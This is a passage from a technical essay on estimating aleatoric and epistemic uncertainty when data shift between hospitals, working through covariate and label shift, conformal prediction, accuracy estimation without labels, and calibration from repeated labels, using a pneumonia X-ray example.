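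Wizgall and colleagues created 312 tasks by varying the type of function, the noise and how well the training data covered the possible inputs. They compared each method's scores with the true values by rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores put the cases in the right order and around 0 if the order is unrelated to the truth. The correlations for the 17 methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Two methods related to Gaussian processes performed best.

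Every method matched the variance of the plausible functions better than it matched the full epistemic part. Jiménez and colleagues would expect this, because the methods mostly measure spread and miss the model's bias. The scores agreed only weakly with the squared distance between the prediction and the true function, the closest of the three targets to the Ghent definition of epistemic uncertainty. This isn't necessarily a fault in the methods, because how close a prediction is to the truth depends partly on luck, which no score calculated from the training data can measure.

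These tasks were also easier than the second hospital's case. The same function generated the training and test outcomes, so there was no concept shift, and Wizgall and colleagues knew the distribution that the functions came from. A developer calculating posterior risk for the second hospital would need a distribution over the ways hospitals can differ, and would face the same problem as the two developers who disagreed about their priors.

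In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found that aleatoric and epistemic scores for image classifiers were strongly correlated, which suggested that the two measured much the same thing. Wizgall and colleagues point out that the true quantities can be correlated too, so correlated scores are not enough to show that a method has failed. In their tasks, the noise and the variance of the plausible functions had a rank correlation of 0.42. Most methods' scores were not much more correlated than that, although one method's two scores had a correlation of 1.00 and so gave the same ranking. Their tasks all involve predicting numbers, however, so the degree of correlation may be different for classifiers.

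### Ranking predictions by their scores

A hospital that wants to send the most uncertain tenth of its X-rays to a radiologist only needs the scores to rank the X-rays correctly, so their values in bits may not need to be accurate. Suppose the model gives three patients probabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.7 for the predicted class, but the true probabilities at the second hospital are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. All three scores understate the uncertainty, but the hospital would still first send the radiologist the patient whose prediction is most likely to be wrong.

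Ovadia and colleagues found this kind of ordering useful on distorted images. Among predictions above a high confidence threshold, ensembles and dropout were more accurate than the other methods. On handwritten digits, the Bayesian method with the lowest accuracy on ordinary images made the most accurate confident predictions after strong distortion. A hospital that lets software handle only the cases it is most confident about might reasonably prefer such a method to one that is more accurate on ordinary images.

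Concept shift can reverse the order. In the first hospital, the model predicts that patients without the note are healthy, but 12.2% of them are sick. Its simplest uncertainty score is 0.122 for these patients and 0.1 for patients with the note, whom it predicts to be sick. Suppose the second hospital accepts the model's predictions for the tenth of cases with the lowest scores and sends the rest to a radiologist. That tenth consists of exactly the patients with the note. The results below assume that only these patients differ between the hospitals.

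| P_test(sick given f) for patients with the note | Accuracy on all patients | Accuracy on the tenth with the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 88% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 50% |
| 0 | 79% | 0% |

In the first row, choosing patients with low scores helps slightly. In the other two, it is worse than choosing patients at random, and in the last row every automated diagnosis is wrong. Ranking by entropy gives the same result because patients with the note also have the lower entropy.

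An ensemble's epistemic score would not necessarily correct the order. If the models count cases, the score depends on how many similar patients were in the training data. Nine times as many of these patients lacked the note as had it, so those with the note would have the higher score and go to the radiologist first. This would protect them in the last row, but only because the changed group happened to be the rarer one. If the second hospital had instead changed its practice for patients without the note, the same rule would have left the software to decide the cases it was most likely to get wrong.

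## What can unlabelled test inputs reveal, and under which assumptions?

The only information a standard score uses from the second hospital is the features of the patient being scored. A month of unlabelled X-rays from that hospital also shows how common each combination of features is there. Whether this helps a developer estimate either kind of uncertainty depends on what the developer assumes about the shift.

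### One set of X-rays, two answers

Suppose 23.125% of the second hospital's patients have the note about the portable machine, compared with 10% at the first. At the first hospital, 90% of patients with the note and 12.2% of those without it have pneumonia. Equivalently, 45% of sick patients and 1.25% of healthy patients there have the note.

Under covariate shift, the first pair of figures also holds at the second hospital, so the share of sick patients there is 0.23125 × 0.9 + 0.76875 × 0.122, or about 30%.

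Under label shift, the second pair carries over, and the share q of sick patients has to explain how common the note has become:

0.45q + 0.0125(1 − q) = 0.23125.

The solution is q = 0.5, so half of the patients are sick. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the note is sick with probability 0.45 × 0.5 / 0.23125, or about 0.973.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are sick | 30.2% | 50% |
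| P_test(sick), with the note | 0.9 | 0.973 |
| P_test(sick), without the note | 0.122 | 0.358 |
| Aleatoric entropy, with the note (bits) | 0.469 | 0.179 |
| Aleatoric entropy, without the note (bits) | 0.536 | 0.941 |
| Divergence of P_model from P_test, with the note (bits) | 0 | 0.058 |
| Divergence of P_model from P_test, without the note (bits) | 0 | 0.265 |
| Accuracy of the model | 88.3% | 71.9% |

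Under either assumption, the developer can fill in a whole column without any diagnoses from the second hospital, so both uncertainties are identifiable. But the two columns differ in every row, and the unlabelled X-rays fit both exactly, so they can't show which assumption is right.

The same unlabelled test inputs can be consistent with label shift, covariate shift, or neither, so the developer has to choose an assumption using outside knowledge. An outbreak of pneumonia would make label shift plausible, while a larger share of frail patients whose individual risk of illness hasn't changed would suggest covariate shift.

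### Reweighting under covariate shift

If covariate shift holds, a developer can estimate the model's accuracy at the second hospital by importance weighting. Each labelled patient from the first hospital gets the weight

w(f) = P_test(f) / P_train(f),

which is 0.23125/0.1 = 2.31 for patients with the note and 0.76875/0.9 = 0.854 for the rest. At the first hospital, the model is wrong about the 1% of patients who are healthy but have the note and the 11% who are sick but lack it. The weighted error is 0.01 × 2.31 + 0.11 × 0.854, or 11.7%, which agrees with the table.

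With thousands of features, nobody can count how often each combination occurs. Instead, the developer can train a second classifier to tell the two hospitals' records apart. Training it requires no diagnoses. If it gives a record the probability p̂ of coming from the second hospital, then p̂/(1 − p̂) is proportional to the record's weight.

Unequal weights make the data less informative. By a common rule of thumb, the effective number of patients is (Σw)²/Σw². In this example, 1,000 labelled patients give an effective number of about 839. If the second hospital mostly treated a kind of patient who made up 1% of the first hospital's records, the effective number would be little more than ten.

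### Conformal prediction

The same weights can correct a method that reports uncertainty as a set of possible diagnoses. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, produces sets that contain the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A simple version works as follows:

1. Set aside some patients with known diagnoses, called calibration patients, whom the model has not learned from.
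2. Give each of them a score for how badly the model did, such as one minus the probability it assigned to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores. With 99 calibration patients, the 90th smallest is the threshold.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the calibration patients, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a bad model, which produces larger sets. But the 90% is an average over patients, and the sets may miss the truth much more often for one kind of patient than for another.

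A shift breaks the argument because the new patient's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repaired it by weighting each calibration patient in proportion to w(f) when setting the threshold. They also included the new patient's weight, treating her score as infinitely high because it is unknown. If covariate shift holds and the weights are right, the sets again contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average, whatever the distribution of diagnoses given the features.

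They tested this by predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections from five features, using 1,503 measurements. Because noise is a number, the method gives an interval instead of a set of classes. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% after a covariate shift. After the same shift, intervals using the true weights contained it 90.8% of the time, and intervals using weights estimated from unlabelled inputs contained it 91.0% of the time.

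This shows that the correction works when its assumptions are true. Tibshirani and colleagues created the shift by resampling the data, which guaranteed that it was a covariate shift. Logistic regression, one of their two ways of estimating the weights, also had exactly the right form for that shift. Their data had only five features, whereas an X-ray has many thousands of pixels, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that correct coverage requires knowing this high-dimensional ratio or approximating it well.

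### Patients unlike any in the training data

The weights also require every combination of features at the second hospital to be possible at the first. If the first hospital never treats children, P_train(f) is zero for a six-year-old and her weight is infinite. In the limit, her infinitely high score receives all the weight, so the prediction set contains every possible diagnosis. This is sensible, because the training data contain no information about her.

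Limiting the weights can hide the problem. One of the classifiers that Tibshirani and colleagues used to estimate weights, a random forest, sometimes gave a case a probability of 1 of coming from the test data. That would have made its weight infinite, so they restricted the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which capped the weights at 99. Suppose a hospital did the same with 10,000 calibration patients whose weights averaged 1. A child with the maximum weight would count for only about 1% of the total. Her 90% prediction set would then look like any other patient's, even though none of the calibration patients were children.

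Unlabelled inputs can also make a neural network less confident about unfamiliar patients. In *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Chan, Alaa and colleagues (2020) considered predicting deaths from prostate cancer in a country whose privacy rules keep the outcomes secret. They trained a network to predict outcomes for labelled patients from elsewhere, and to make its predictions vary more for records from the new country than for the labelled records. These two goals conflict where the populations overlap, so the variance rises mainly where labelled patients are scarce.

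Chan and colleagues point out that an exact Bayesian calculation with a suitable prior wouldn't need the unlabelled records, so their method compensates for the approximations in practical networks. They assume covariate shift, so they can treat the probability of each class given the input as unchanged and concentrate on the lack of data.

### Correcting for label shift

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) describe a model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. They want to know the real January rate, which may be even higher because a model trained when pneumonia was rare tends to miss some cases.

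Their method uses only the model's predictions:

1. On held-out labelled patients from the first hospital, measure how often the model predicts each class for patients of each true class.
2. Run the model on the second hospital's unlabelled X-rays and record how often it predicts each class.
3. Find the class frequencies that would turn the rates from step 1 into the shares from step 2.

The portable-machine model predicts "sick" exactly when a patient has the note, so step 3 is the equation that gave q = 0.5. The estimate is right even though the model detects only 45% of sick patients. Under label shift, a model whose error rates within each class stay the same is as useful for estimating q as an accurate one, apart from sampling error.

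The method works only if the shift is a label shift, every class at the second hospital occurs in the training data, and the model's predictions separate the classes. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate then approaches the true frequencies as the data grow. A weak model needs more data because step 3 divides by the difference between the rates at which the model predicts "sick" for sick and healthy patients. Here the difference is 0.45 − 0.0125 = 0.4375. With 1,000 unlabelled X-rays, the share of "sick" predictions has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and the estimate of q has a standard error of about 3 points, even if the first hospital's rates are known exactly. If the model found only 5% of sick patients, the standard error of q would be almost twelve times as large, before counting any change in the error of the share.

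With the new class frequencies, the developer can correct every prediction. The odds of illness were 1 to 4 at the first hospital and are 1 to 1 at the second, so each patient's odds are four times as high. For patients with the note, odds of 9 to 1 become 36 to 1, which is the probability of 0.973 in the table. The correction can be very large. If label shift had been the only difference between Zech and colleagues' X-rays from Mount Sinai (34.2% with pneumonia) and the NIH (1.2%), a correct probability of 0.9 at Mount Sinai would have become 0.17 at the NIH. But there were other differences, so this calculation would have been unsafe.

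*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) extends conformal prediction to this case. It weights calibration patients by their diagnosis instead of their features, so each sick patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each healthy one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The guarantee is exact if the developer knows these weights. If the developer estimates them, for example with the method of Lipton and colleagues, the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data and under some technical conditions. In an experiment on wine quality, prediction sets with estimated weights did slightly worse than sets with the true weights, but much better than uncorrected sets.

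The choice between the two corrections affects which diagnoses the hospital receives. Suppose it wants sets that contain the right diagnosis for at least 85% of patients, and has many calibration patients. With weights for covariate shift, the model's most likely diagnosis is estimated to be right 88.3% of the time, so every patient gets a single diagnosis. With weights for label shift, the estimate is only 71.9%, so the threshold has to rise, and the 77% of patients without the note get the set "pneumonia or no pneumonia". If the developer assumes covariate shift and the truth is label shift, the hospital receives single diagnoses that are right for 71.9% of patients, below the 85% target.

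The safer sets aren't much use either, because a set that includes both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" rules nothing out. Podkopaev and Ramdas acknowledge this problem with two classes and suggest using calibrated probabilities instead. They also agree with the main point of the Ghent argument, calling it "hopeless" to reason about uncertainty on new data without information about the type of shift.

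### Can the X-rays show that an assumption is wrong?

Unlabelled inputs can sometimes refute the assumption of label shift. Under label shift, the share of patients with the note must lie between 1.25%, if everyone is healthy, and 45%, if everyone is sick. If 60% of the second hospital's patients had the note, the equation would give a share of sick patients of 134%, which is impossible, so something other than the frequency of pneumonia must have changed.

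The test becomes stricter with more features. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the first hospital's patients by the estimated class frequencies and checking whether their features then resemble those at the second hospital. For example, the reweighted data might imply that 40% of the second hospital's patients have a fever when only 25% do. A large enough sample would show that this mismatch isn't due to chance.

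Passing the test doesn't prove that label shift occurred. In the example with 23.125%, the reweighted data match perfectly, but they would also match under covariate shift. The example by Garg and colleagues has the same ambiguity with a continuous feature.

Covariate shift is harder to refute because it doesn't restrict how common each combination of features is. If every combination in the unlabelled inputs also occurs at the first hospital, those inputs cannot contradict the assumption. This may be one reason developers find it convenient, but it isn't evidence that the assumption holds. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, repeat Michael Jordan's argument that covariate shifts are in practice no more plausible than more general shifts, especially when unobserved factors affect both the features and the outcome.

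### Assuming only that the shift is small

A developer who can't say what type of shift has occurred may still be willing to assume a bound on its size. One measure of size is the total variation distance between P_train and P_test, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It also equals half the sum of |P_test(c, f) − P_train(c, f)| over all combinations of class and features.

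"The model's prediction is wrong" is one such event. For a fixed model, it consists of all the combinations (c, f) in which c is not the class predicted for f. Its probability under P_train is the training-distribution error, and its probability under P_test is the test error. The two errors can therefore differ by at most the total variation distance:

|test error − training-distribution error| ≤ total variation distance.

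If the error on the training distribution is 0.08 and the distance is at most 0.05, the test error is between 0.03 and 0.13. The derivation does not depend on the type of shift or the kind of model.

The bound can be exact. At the three original hospitals, 10% of patients had the note, and 90%, 50% and none of those patients, respectively, were sick. The hospitals' distances from the first hospital are 0, 0.04 and 0.09. The model's error at the first hospital is 0.12, so the bound allows errors of up to 0.12, 0.16 and 0.21, which are exactly the model's errors at the three hospitals.

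The distance between the joint distributions is hard to find because unlabelled X-rays give only a lower bound on it, which is the distance between the two feature distributions. The joint distance can be much larger. In the example with 23.125%, the features differ by 0.131, while the joint distributions differ by 0.131 under covariate shift and 0.30 under label shift. At the three original hospitals, the features don't differ at all. So unlabelled data can show that a shift is too large for the developer's assumption, but never that it is small enough.

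Even a correct limit on the distance may tell a doctor little about one patient. Suppose the distance is at most 0.05 and 10% of patients at both hospitals have the note. All of the shift could fall on these patients, so their probability of illness could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and their aleatoric entropy anywhere from 0 to 1 bit, the same range as with no limit. The limit is useful for accuracy across the whole hospital, but in a group that makes up a share m of the patients, a class probability can change by as much as the distance divided by m.

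A developer can also use a limit on the shift to make prediction sets more robust. With a distance of 0.05, any event can become at most five percentage points more common, including the event that a set misses the true diagnosis. A developer who wants 90% coverage after the shift can therefore set the threshold to cover 95% of calibration patients.

Cauchois and colleagues developed a method of this kind for other measures of distance. One is a version of the chi-squared divergence, half the sum of (P_test − P_train)²/P_train. If this divergence is at most 0.01, covering about 93.5% of calibration patients is enough to guarantee 90% coverage at the second hospital, given a large calibration sample. If it is at most 0.1, the developer has to cover about 97.3%. In the example with 23.125%, the divergence is 0.096 under covariate shift and 0.281 under label shift, so an allowance of 0.1 would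 be enough only under covariate shift. When the shift exceeds the allowance, the guaranteed coverage falls gradually.

Cauchois and colleagues choose the allowance using labelled data from the first hospital. They look for large groups of calibration patients, such as the oldest third, for whom the model's scores are worst, then make the allowance big enough to maintain coverage in most of these groups. They reason that future patients may differ from present ones at least as much as present ones differ among themselves. They call this method well motivated but heuristic, which seems fair. It could protect the hospital against an influx of older patients, but no group at the first hospital would reveal that the second uses its portable machine differently.

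They tested the method on new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which other researchers had collected by carefully following the original procedures. Ordinary conformal sets contained the right class for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of the intended 95%, and for 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage whichever of three methods set the allowance, and they weren't substantially larger. This is encouraging for mild shifts. It also shows that even a deliberate attempt to reproduce a dataset can shift the distribution enough to invalidate the usual guarantee.

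### Predicting accuracy without labels

Other methods predict a model's accuracy at the second hospital from patterns that have held in many datasets, rather than from an explicit assumption about the shift.

The simplest method estimates accuracy as the average probability that the model gives to its predicted class, so an average of 0.9 gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. This estimate is right only if the model is still calibrated at the second hospital.

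Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose the model is correct for 88% of held-out patients at the first hospital. The developer finds the confidence level that the model exceeds for 88% of those patients. If the model exceeds that level for only 80% of patients at the second hospital, its estimated accuracy there is 80%. The model doesn't have to be calibrated, but the share of patients for whom its confidence exceeds that level has to match its accuracy at the second hospital too.

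In 2022, Garg and colleagues compared these methods on image and text datasets. The table gives average errors in percentage points for some of the image datasets, after temperature scaling on the original data. The ATC errors are for the version that measures confidence by entropy.

| Test images | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected or differently styled images | 6.0 | 0.8 |
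| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classes are broad categories, and the test images show kinds of object within each category that were absent from training. A comparable shift in a hospital would be a form of pneumonia that none of the training patients had. ATC was still the best method, but an estimate that is typically wrong by 18 points could make a poor model look acceptable.

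Garg and colleagues also studied an artificial problem with one reliable feature and one misleading one. ATC estimates accuracy correctly when only the link between the misleading feature and the class changes. If the reliable feature also covers a narrower range of values in the test data, the estimate is too high.

More recent results vary just as widely. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), ATC had an average error of 2.9 points on one classification task and 35.6 on another. Setting a separate threshold for each class reduced the larger error to 27.4 points. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains why both ATC and average confidence can fail for radar. Changes in the surroundings can alter the probability that an echo comes from a real target, so the previously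 learned relationship between confidence and error may no longer hold.

Another approach uses agreement between models. Two networks agree on an X-ray if they predict the same class, so checking agreement requires no diagnosis. Earlier work had found that a network's accuracy on new data is often an almost exact linear function of its accuracy on the original data, once both are on a suitable scale. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifted datasets and found that when this linear relationship holds, agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line.

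A developer can use this in three steps:

1. Measure how often many pairs of networks agree at each hospital.
2. Convert the shares to the probit scale, which uses the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and fit a line from the first hospital's values to the second's.
3. If the line fits well, apply it to a network's known accuracy at the first hospital to predict its accuracy at the second.

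For a dataset of satellite images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. A network with 60% accuracy on the original data has a probit value of 0.253, which the line maps to 0.121, or a predicted accuracy of 54.8%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 53.1%, less than two points lower. Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2% on datasets where the lines hold.

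The lines don't always hold. For images of cancer tissue, a line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. A developer can see the poor fit in agreement without labels and treat it as a warning. The method still predicted accuracy better than its competitors on such datasets. The two lines also matched only for neural networks, not for other models such as random forests, and nobody has shown that they must match. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) notes that researchers had tested both ATC and disagreement mainly on covariate shift in images and text. The paper's own label-free estimate of accuracy, for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, followed the true accuracy closely but not exactly in a synthetic test. Its correction overshot on two other datasets.

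A good fit can also be misleading. At the three original hospitals, the patients' features have the same distribution, so any two networks agree equally often at each of them. The agreement line therefore has slope 1 and intercept 0 and fits perfectly. The method would predict that the model's accuracy is 88% at all three, but the true figures are 88%, 84% and 79%.

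## How much do labelled test data restore?

A random sample of diagnoses from the second hospital could expose this mistake. Detavernier and De Bock write that nobody can quantify epistemic uncertainty without labelled data from P_test. Such data are enough to measure how wrong the model is on average, but dividing that error into a part due to chance and a part due to ignorance usually requires more than one label for the same case.

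### Measuring the total error

Suppose the second hospital picks n patients at random, establishes their diagnoses and records the share that the model gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that this share differs from the true error rate by t or more:

probability ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

For a margin of 0.05 and a 0.05 probability of exceeding it, n has to be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, so 738 labels are enough. This number does not depend on the model, the number of features or the kind of shift, because the labels come from P_test itself. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises the number to 18,445.

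In the last example, agreement between networks suggested an accuracy of 88% at all three hospitals. If a hospital measures an accuracy of 79% on 738 labelled cases, it can be confident that the true accuracy is between 74% and 84%, which excludes 88%. If it measures 84%, it would need a larger sample to exclude 88%.

The patients have to be a random sample. If doctors confirm only the diagnoses the software marked as doubtful, the sample will contain too many hard cases and the estimated error will probably be too high.

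About 74 of the 738 patients would have the note about the portable machine. By the same inequality, the hospital can use their 74 labels to estimate, to within 0.16, the share of them who are sick, which is enough to tell 0.9 from 0.5 or 0. The hospital then knows P_test(sick | f) roughly and can calculate both uncertainties from it. This works because the note is the only feature and many patients share it. If every patient has a different X-ray, the hospital can still estimate the error rate from 738 labels, but it can no longer estimate any patient's probability of illness from them.

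### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Each label takes a doctor's time, while the software can read every X-ray in the archive. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to use both. To estimate an average, such as the share of patients with pneumonia, they calculate

estimate = (average prediction for N unlabelled patients) − (average of prediction minus truth for n labelled patients).

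The second term, which they call the rectifier, measures the model's bias and removes it. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(σ²₁/n + σ²₂/N),

where σ²₁ is the variance of the prediction minus the truth, and σ²₂ is the variance of the prediction. With many unlabelled patients, the first part matters most, so an accurate model gives a narrow interval.

Suppose the second hospital has 738 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled X-rays, and its patients resemble those at the first hospital. The model predicts "sick" for 10% of the patients. The labels show that this is about ten percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is about 20%. Its margin of error is 2.5 points, compared with 2.9 points from the labels alone. A more accurate model would reduce the margin further. If the model made errors on only 4% of patients, split evenly between missed cases and false alarms, combining its predictions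 with the 738 labels would give the same margin as about 2,280 labels alone.

A bad model makes the interval wider, but it is still valid. If none of the patients with the note are sick, the margin is 3.4 points with the predictions and 2.3 without them. *PPI++* (2023), a later version of the method, avoids most of this widening by using the data to set how much weight the predictions get. In theory and experiments, it was essentially never worse than using the labels alone.

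A developer can estimate the model's error rate in the same way, by treating "the model is wrong" as the outcome and the uncertainty score as a prediction of that outcome. This reduces the number of labels needed only if the scores separate the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. In the portable-machine example, patients with and without the note have almost the same score, so the unlabelled X-rays would add almost nothing to the estimate.

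Angelopoulos and colleagues assume nothing about how good the model is, but their basic method requires the labelled and unlabelled patients to come from the same distribution. Labels from the first hospital would therefore correct the model's bias there, but not necessarily at another hospital. The method also estimates population averages without separating the part due to chance from the part due to ignorance.

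### Splitting the error

Squared error makes the division easy to see. Let y be 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, p the true probability of illness, and q the probability that the model gives. Then

expected (y − q)² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first part, the variance of the outcome, corresponds to the entropy in the decomposition of log loss, and the second part to the divergence. For q = 0.9, the values for the three hospitals are as follows.

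| True probability p | Chance, p(1 − p) | Model's error, (p − q)² | Expected squared error | How often two independent labels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0% |

Squared error always lies between 0 and 1, so 738 labels also estimate its average to within 0.05. But if each patient has a different X-ray and one label, the hospital learns only the average total, not how much of it comes from wrong probabilities and how much from uncertainty that remains once the X-ray is known. The thousand patients from earlier all received a probability of 0.9, and 900 of them were sick. Their average squared error is 0.09 whether each had a 90% chance of illness or the X-rays determined every diagnosis.

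A second, independent label for each X-ray can separate the two explanations. The two labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the chance part. Among the thousand patients, about 180 pairs of labels would disagree if everyone had a 90% chance of illness, and none would if the X-rays determined the diagnosis. With 738 pairs, the hospital can estimate the rate of disagreement to within 0.05, and therefore the average chance part to within 0.025.

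The pairs can also be used to estimate the model's error. If the two labels are y₁ and y₂, the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) has an expected value of (p − q)², because the chance errors in independent labels cancel on average. The product is very noisy for one patient, so it too must be averaged over a group. Labelled test data can therefore restore both Ghent quantities as averages, provided the cases have repeated labels.

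### Training a model on pairs

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to estimate its own error using pairs of labels for the same input. The model predicts the first label, receives it, and then predicts the second. They compare this to letting a student copy someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the subject.

Suppose a model gives a group of X-rays a 0.5 probability of pneumonia. If every image is truly ambiguous, a first label of "sick" carries no information about the second, and the prediction should stay at 0.5. If half the images are clearly sick and half clearly healthy, but the model can't tell them apart, the prediction should rise to 1. The estimated variance of the true probability is

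P(sick) · [P(second label sick, given first label sick) − P(sick)],

which is 0 in the first case and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated for pairs exactly when its average probabilities and estimated variances are right for each group of inputs that it treats alike. For such a model, if the variance for a group is V, the true probability is within √(V/β) of the predicted one for at least a share 1 − β of the group. With V = 0.0005 and β = 0.05, at least 95% of the patients in the group have a true probability within 0.1 of the prediction.

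Real models are not perfectly calibrated, so for two classes they also give a correction that uses held-out pairs of labels and assumes nothing about P(c | f) or the model. Barber's limit on intervals doesn't apply, because it concerns data with one label per case. The correction uses the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q). In a simplified version, suppose the model gives every patient a probability of 0.9 and is right. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval from about 0.43 to 1 with 10,000 pairs, and from 0.75 to 1 with a million. This allows a 5% risk that the sample is misleading and lets 5% of patients fall outside the interval. With single labels and the same combined risk, Barber's formula gives a minimum average length of 0.5 however much data there is. Pairs have no such minimum, but narrow intervals still need a lot of them.

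Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The models had to predict how people's answers would divide, so the researchers could compare each model's estimated variance with its actual squared error. In a harder version of the task, they added classes, scrambled the middle of each image and retrained the models. SNGP is a network designed to be sensitive to distance from the training data.

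| Method | Estimated, original task | Actual, original task | Estimated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate stayed the same while its real error almost tripled. The networks trained on pairs gave estimates much closer to their real error, and the SNGP version was as accurate as the ensemble on the original task. However, the training and test images for each task came from the same source, so the experiment shows how much pairs from the right distribution can help but doesn't test whether the estimates stay reliable after a shift.

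In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π. They divided the probability the model gave each statement by the probability it gave the same statement after seeing it as a first answer. If the model is calibrated, the share of false statements is at most one minus this ratio. The bound generally held, but the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model.

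### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the idea from pairs to any number of labels. Their procedure can start from an ordinary classifier:

1. Put cases with similar predictions into a group.
2. Collect k independent labels for each of a sample of cases in the group.
3. Record the shares of each class among the labels for each case.
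4. Use this collection of shares as the prediction for everyone in the group.

The prediction is now a mixture of possible probabilities instead of one probability. It is higher-order calibrated if it matches the mixture of true probabilities in the group. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the aleatoric score then equals the group's average aleatoric uncertainty, whatever the distribution of the data. The epistemic score equals the average divergence of the true probabilities from the group's mean. Two patients in the same group still get the same scores, even if one has a clear diagnosis and the other an ambiguous one.

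Two labels per case are enough if aleatoric uncertainty is measured by p(1 − p), but more are needed if it is measured by entropy. Suppose that in one group, half the patients have a 25% chance of illness and half have a 75% chance. In another group, three quarters of the patients have a 50% chance, and the rest are evenly split between those certain to be ill and those certain to be healthy. Pairs of labels disagree 37.5% of the time in both groups, but the average entropy is 0.81 bits in the first and 0.75 bits in the second. Three labels per patient would not be enough to distinguish the groups, but four would.

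More labels per case also mean more possible combinations of labels, so the theorem requires more cases. For two classes and two labels, it guarantees an error of at most 0.05 in the estimated distribution of label shares, with 95% confidence, from about 4,060 cases per group. For ten classes, it requires about 33,000 cases with two labels each, or 51 million with ten labels each. These worst-case figures are pessimistic, and in their own experiment on CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues used only 5,000 images to calibrate a network with 100 groups. The error in its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty fell as they used more labels per image, and using more than two clearly helped. Images with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects that people recognised easily, but from odd angles or very close up, while those with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were often blurred or otherwise ambiguous.

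The guarantee is about a group average, so even covariate shift can invalidate it. Suppose half of a group's X-rays at the first hospital are ambiguous, with p = 0.5, and the rest are clear, with p = 0 or 1. The average of p(1 − p) is then 0.125. If 90% of the group's X-rays at the second hospital are ambiguous, the average there is 0.225, even though any given X-ray would have the same p at both hospitals. The second hospital would need to collect its own pairs.

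In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) study how many pairs are needed to check and correct an existing model's scores. Without further structure, the error in measuring calibration may not disappear, even with unlimited pairs. They solve this by adding a little random noise to the model's average prediction and variance before using them. The measurement error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs, and they prove that no method can do fundamentally better in this setting.

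In one simulation, an ensemble was deliberately trained on only 24 examples. The correlation between its reported variance and the true variance was 0.10, and rose to 0.74 after a correction using 20,000 pairs. In another simulation, a clinic had to decide which borderline patients to refer to specialists. The raw scores ranked the patients correctly but were too low, so a clinic that required a modest expected benefit would have referred none of the patients it could help.

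Ciosek and colleagues also used real votes from crowd workers on the sentiment of 300 texts about the weather, with 20 votes per text. The task was to find texts on which two new workers would disagree. Among the 5% of texts that the corrected scores ranked highest, workers disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 30.9% for a method that corrected only the average prediction. However, the researchers constructed the scores so that neither the average nor the variance was informative by itself, so the result shows that pairs contain useful information, but not how much a typical model would gain.

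### When repeated labels are missing or misleading

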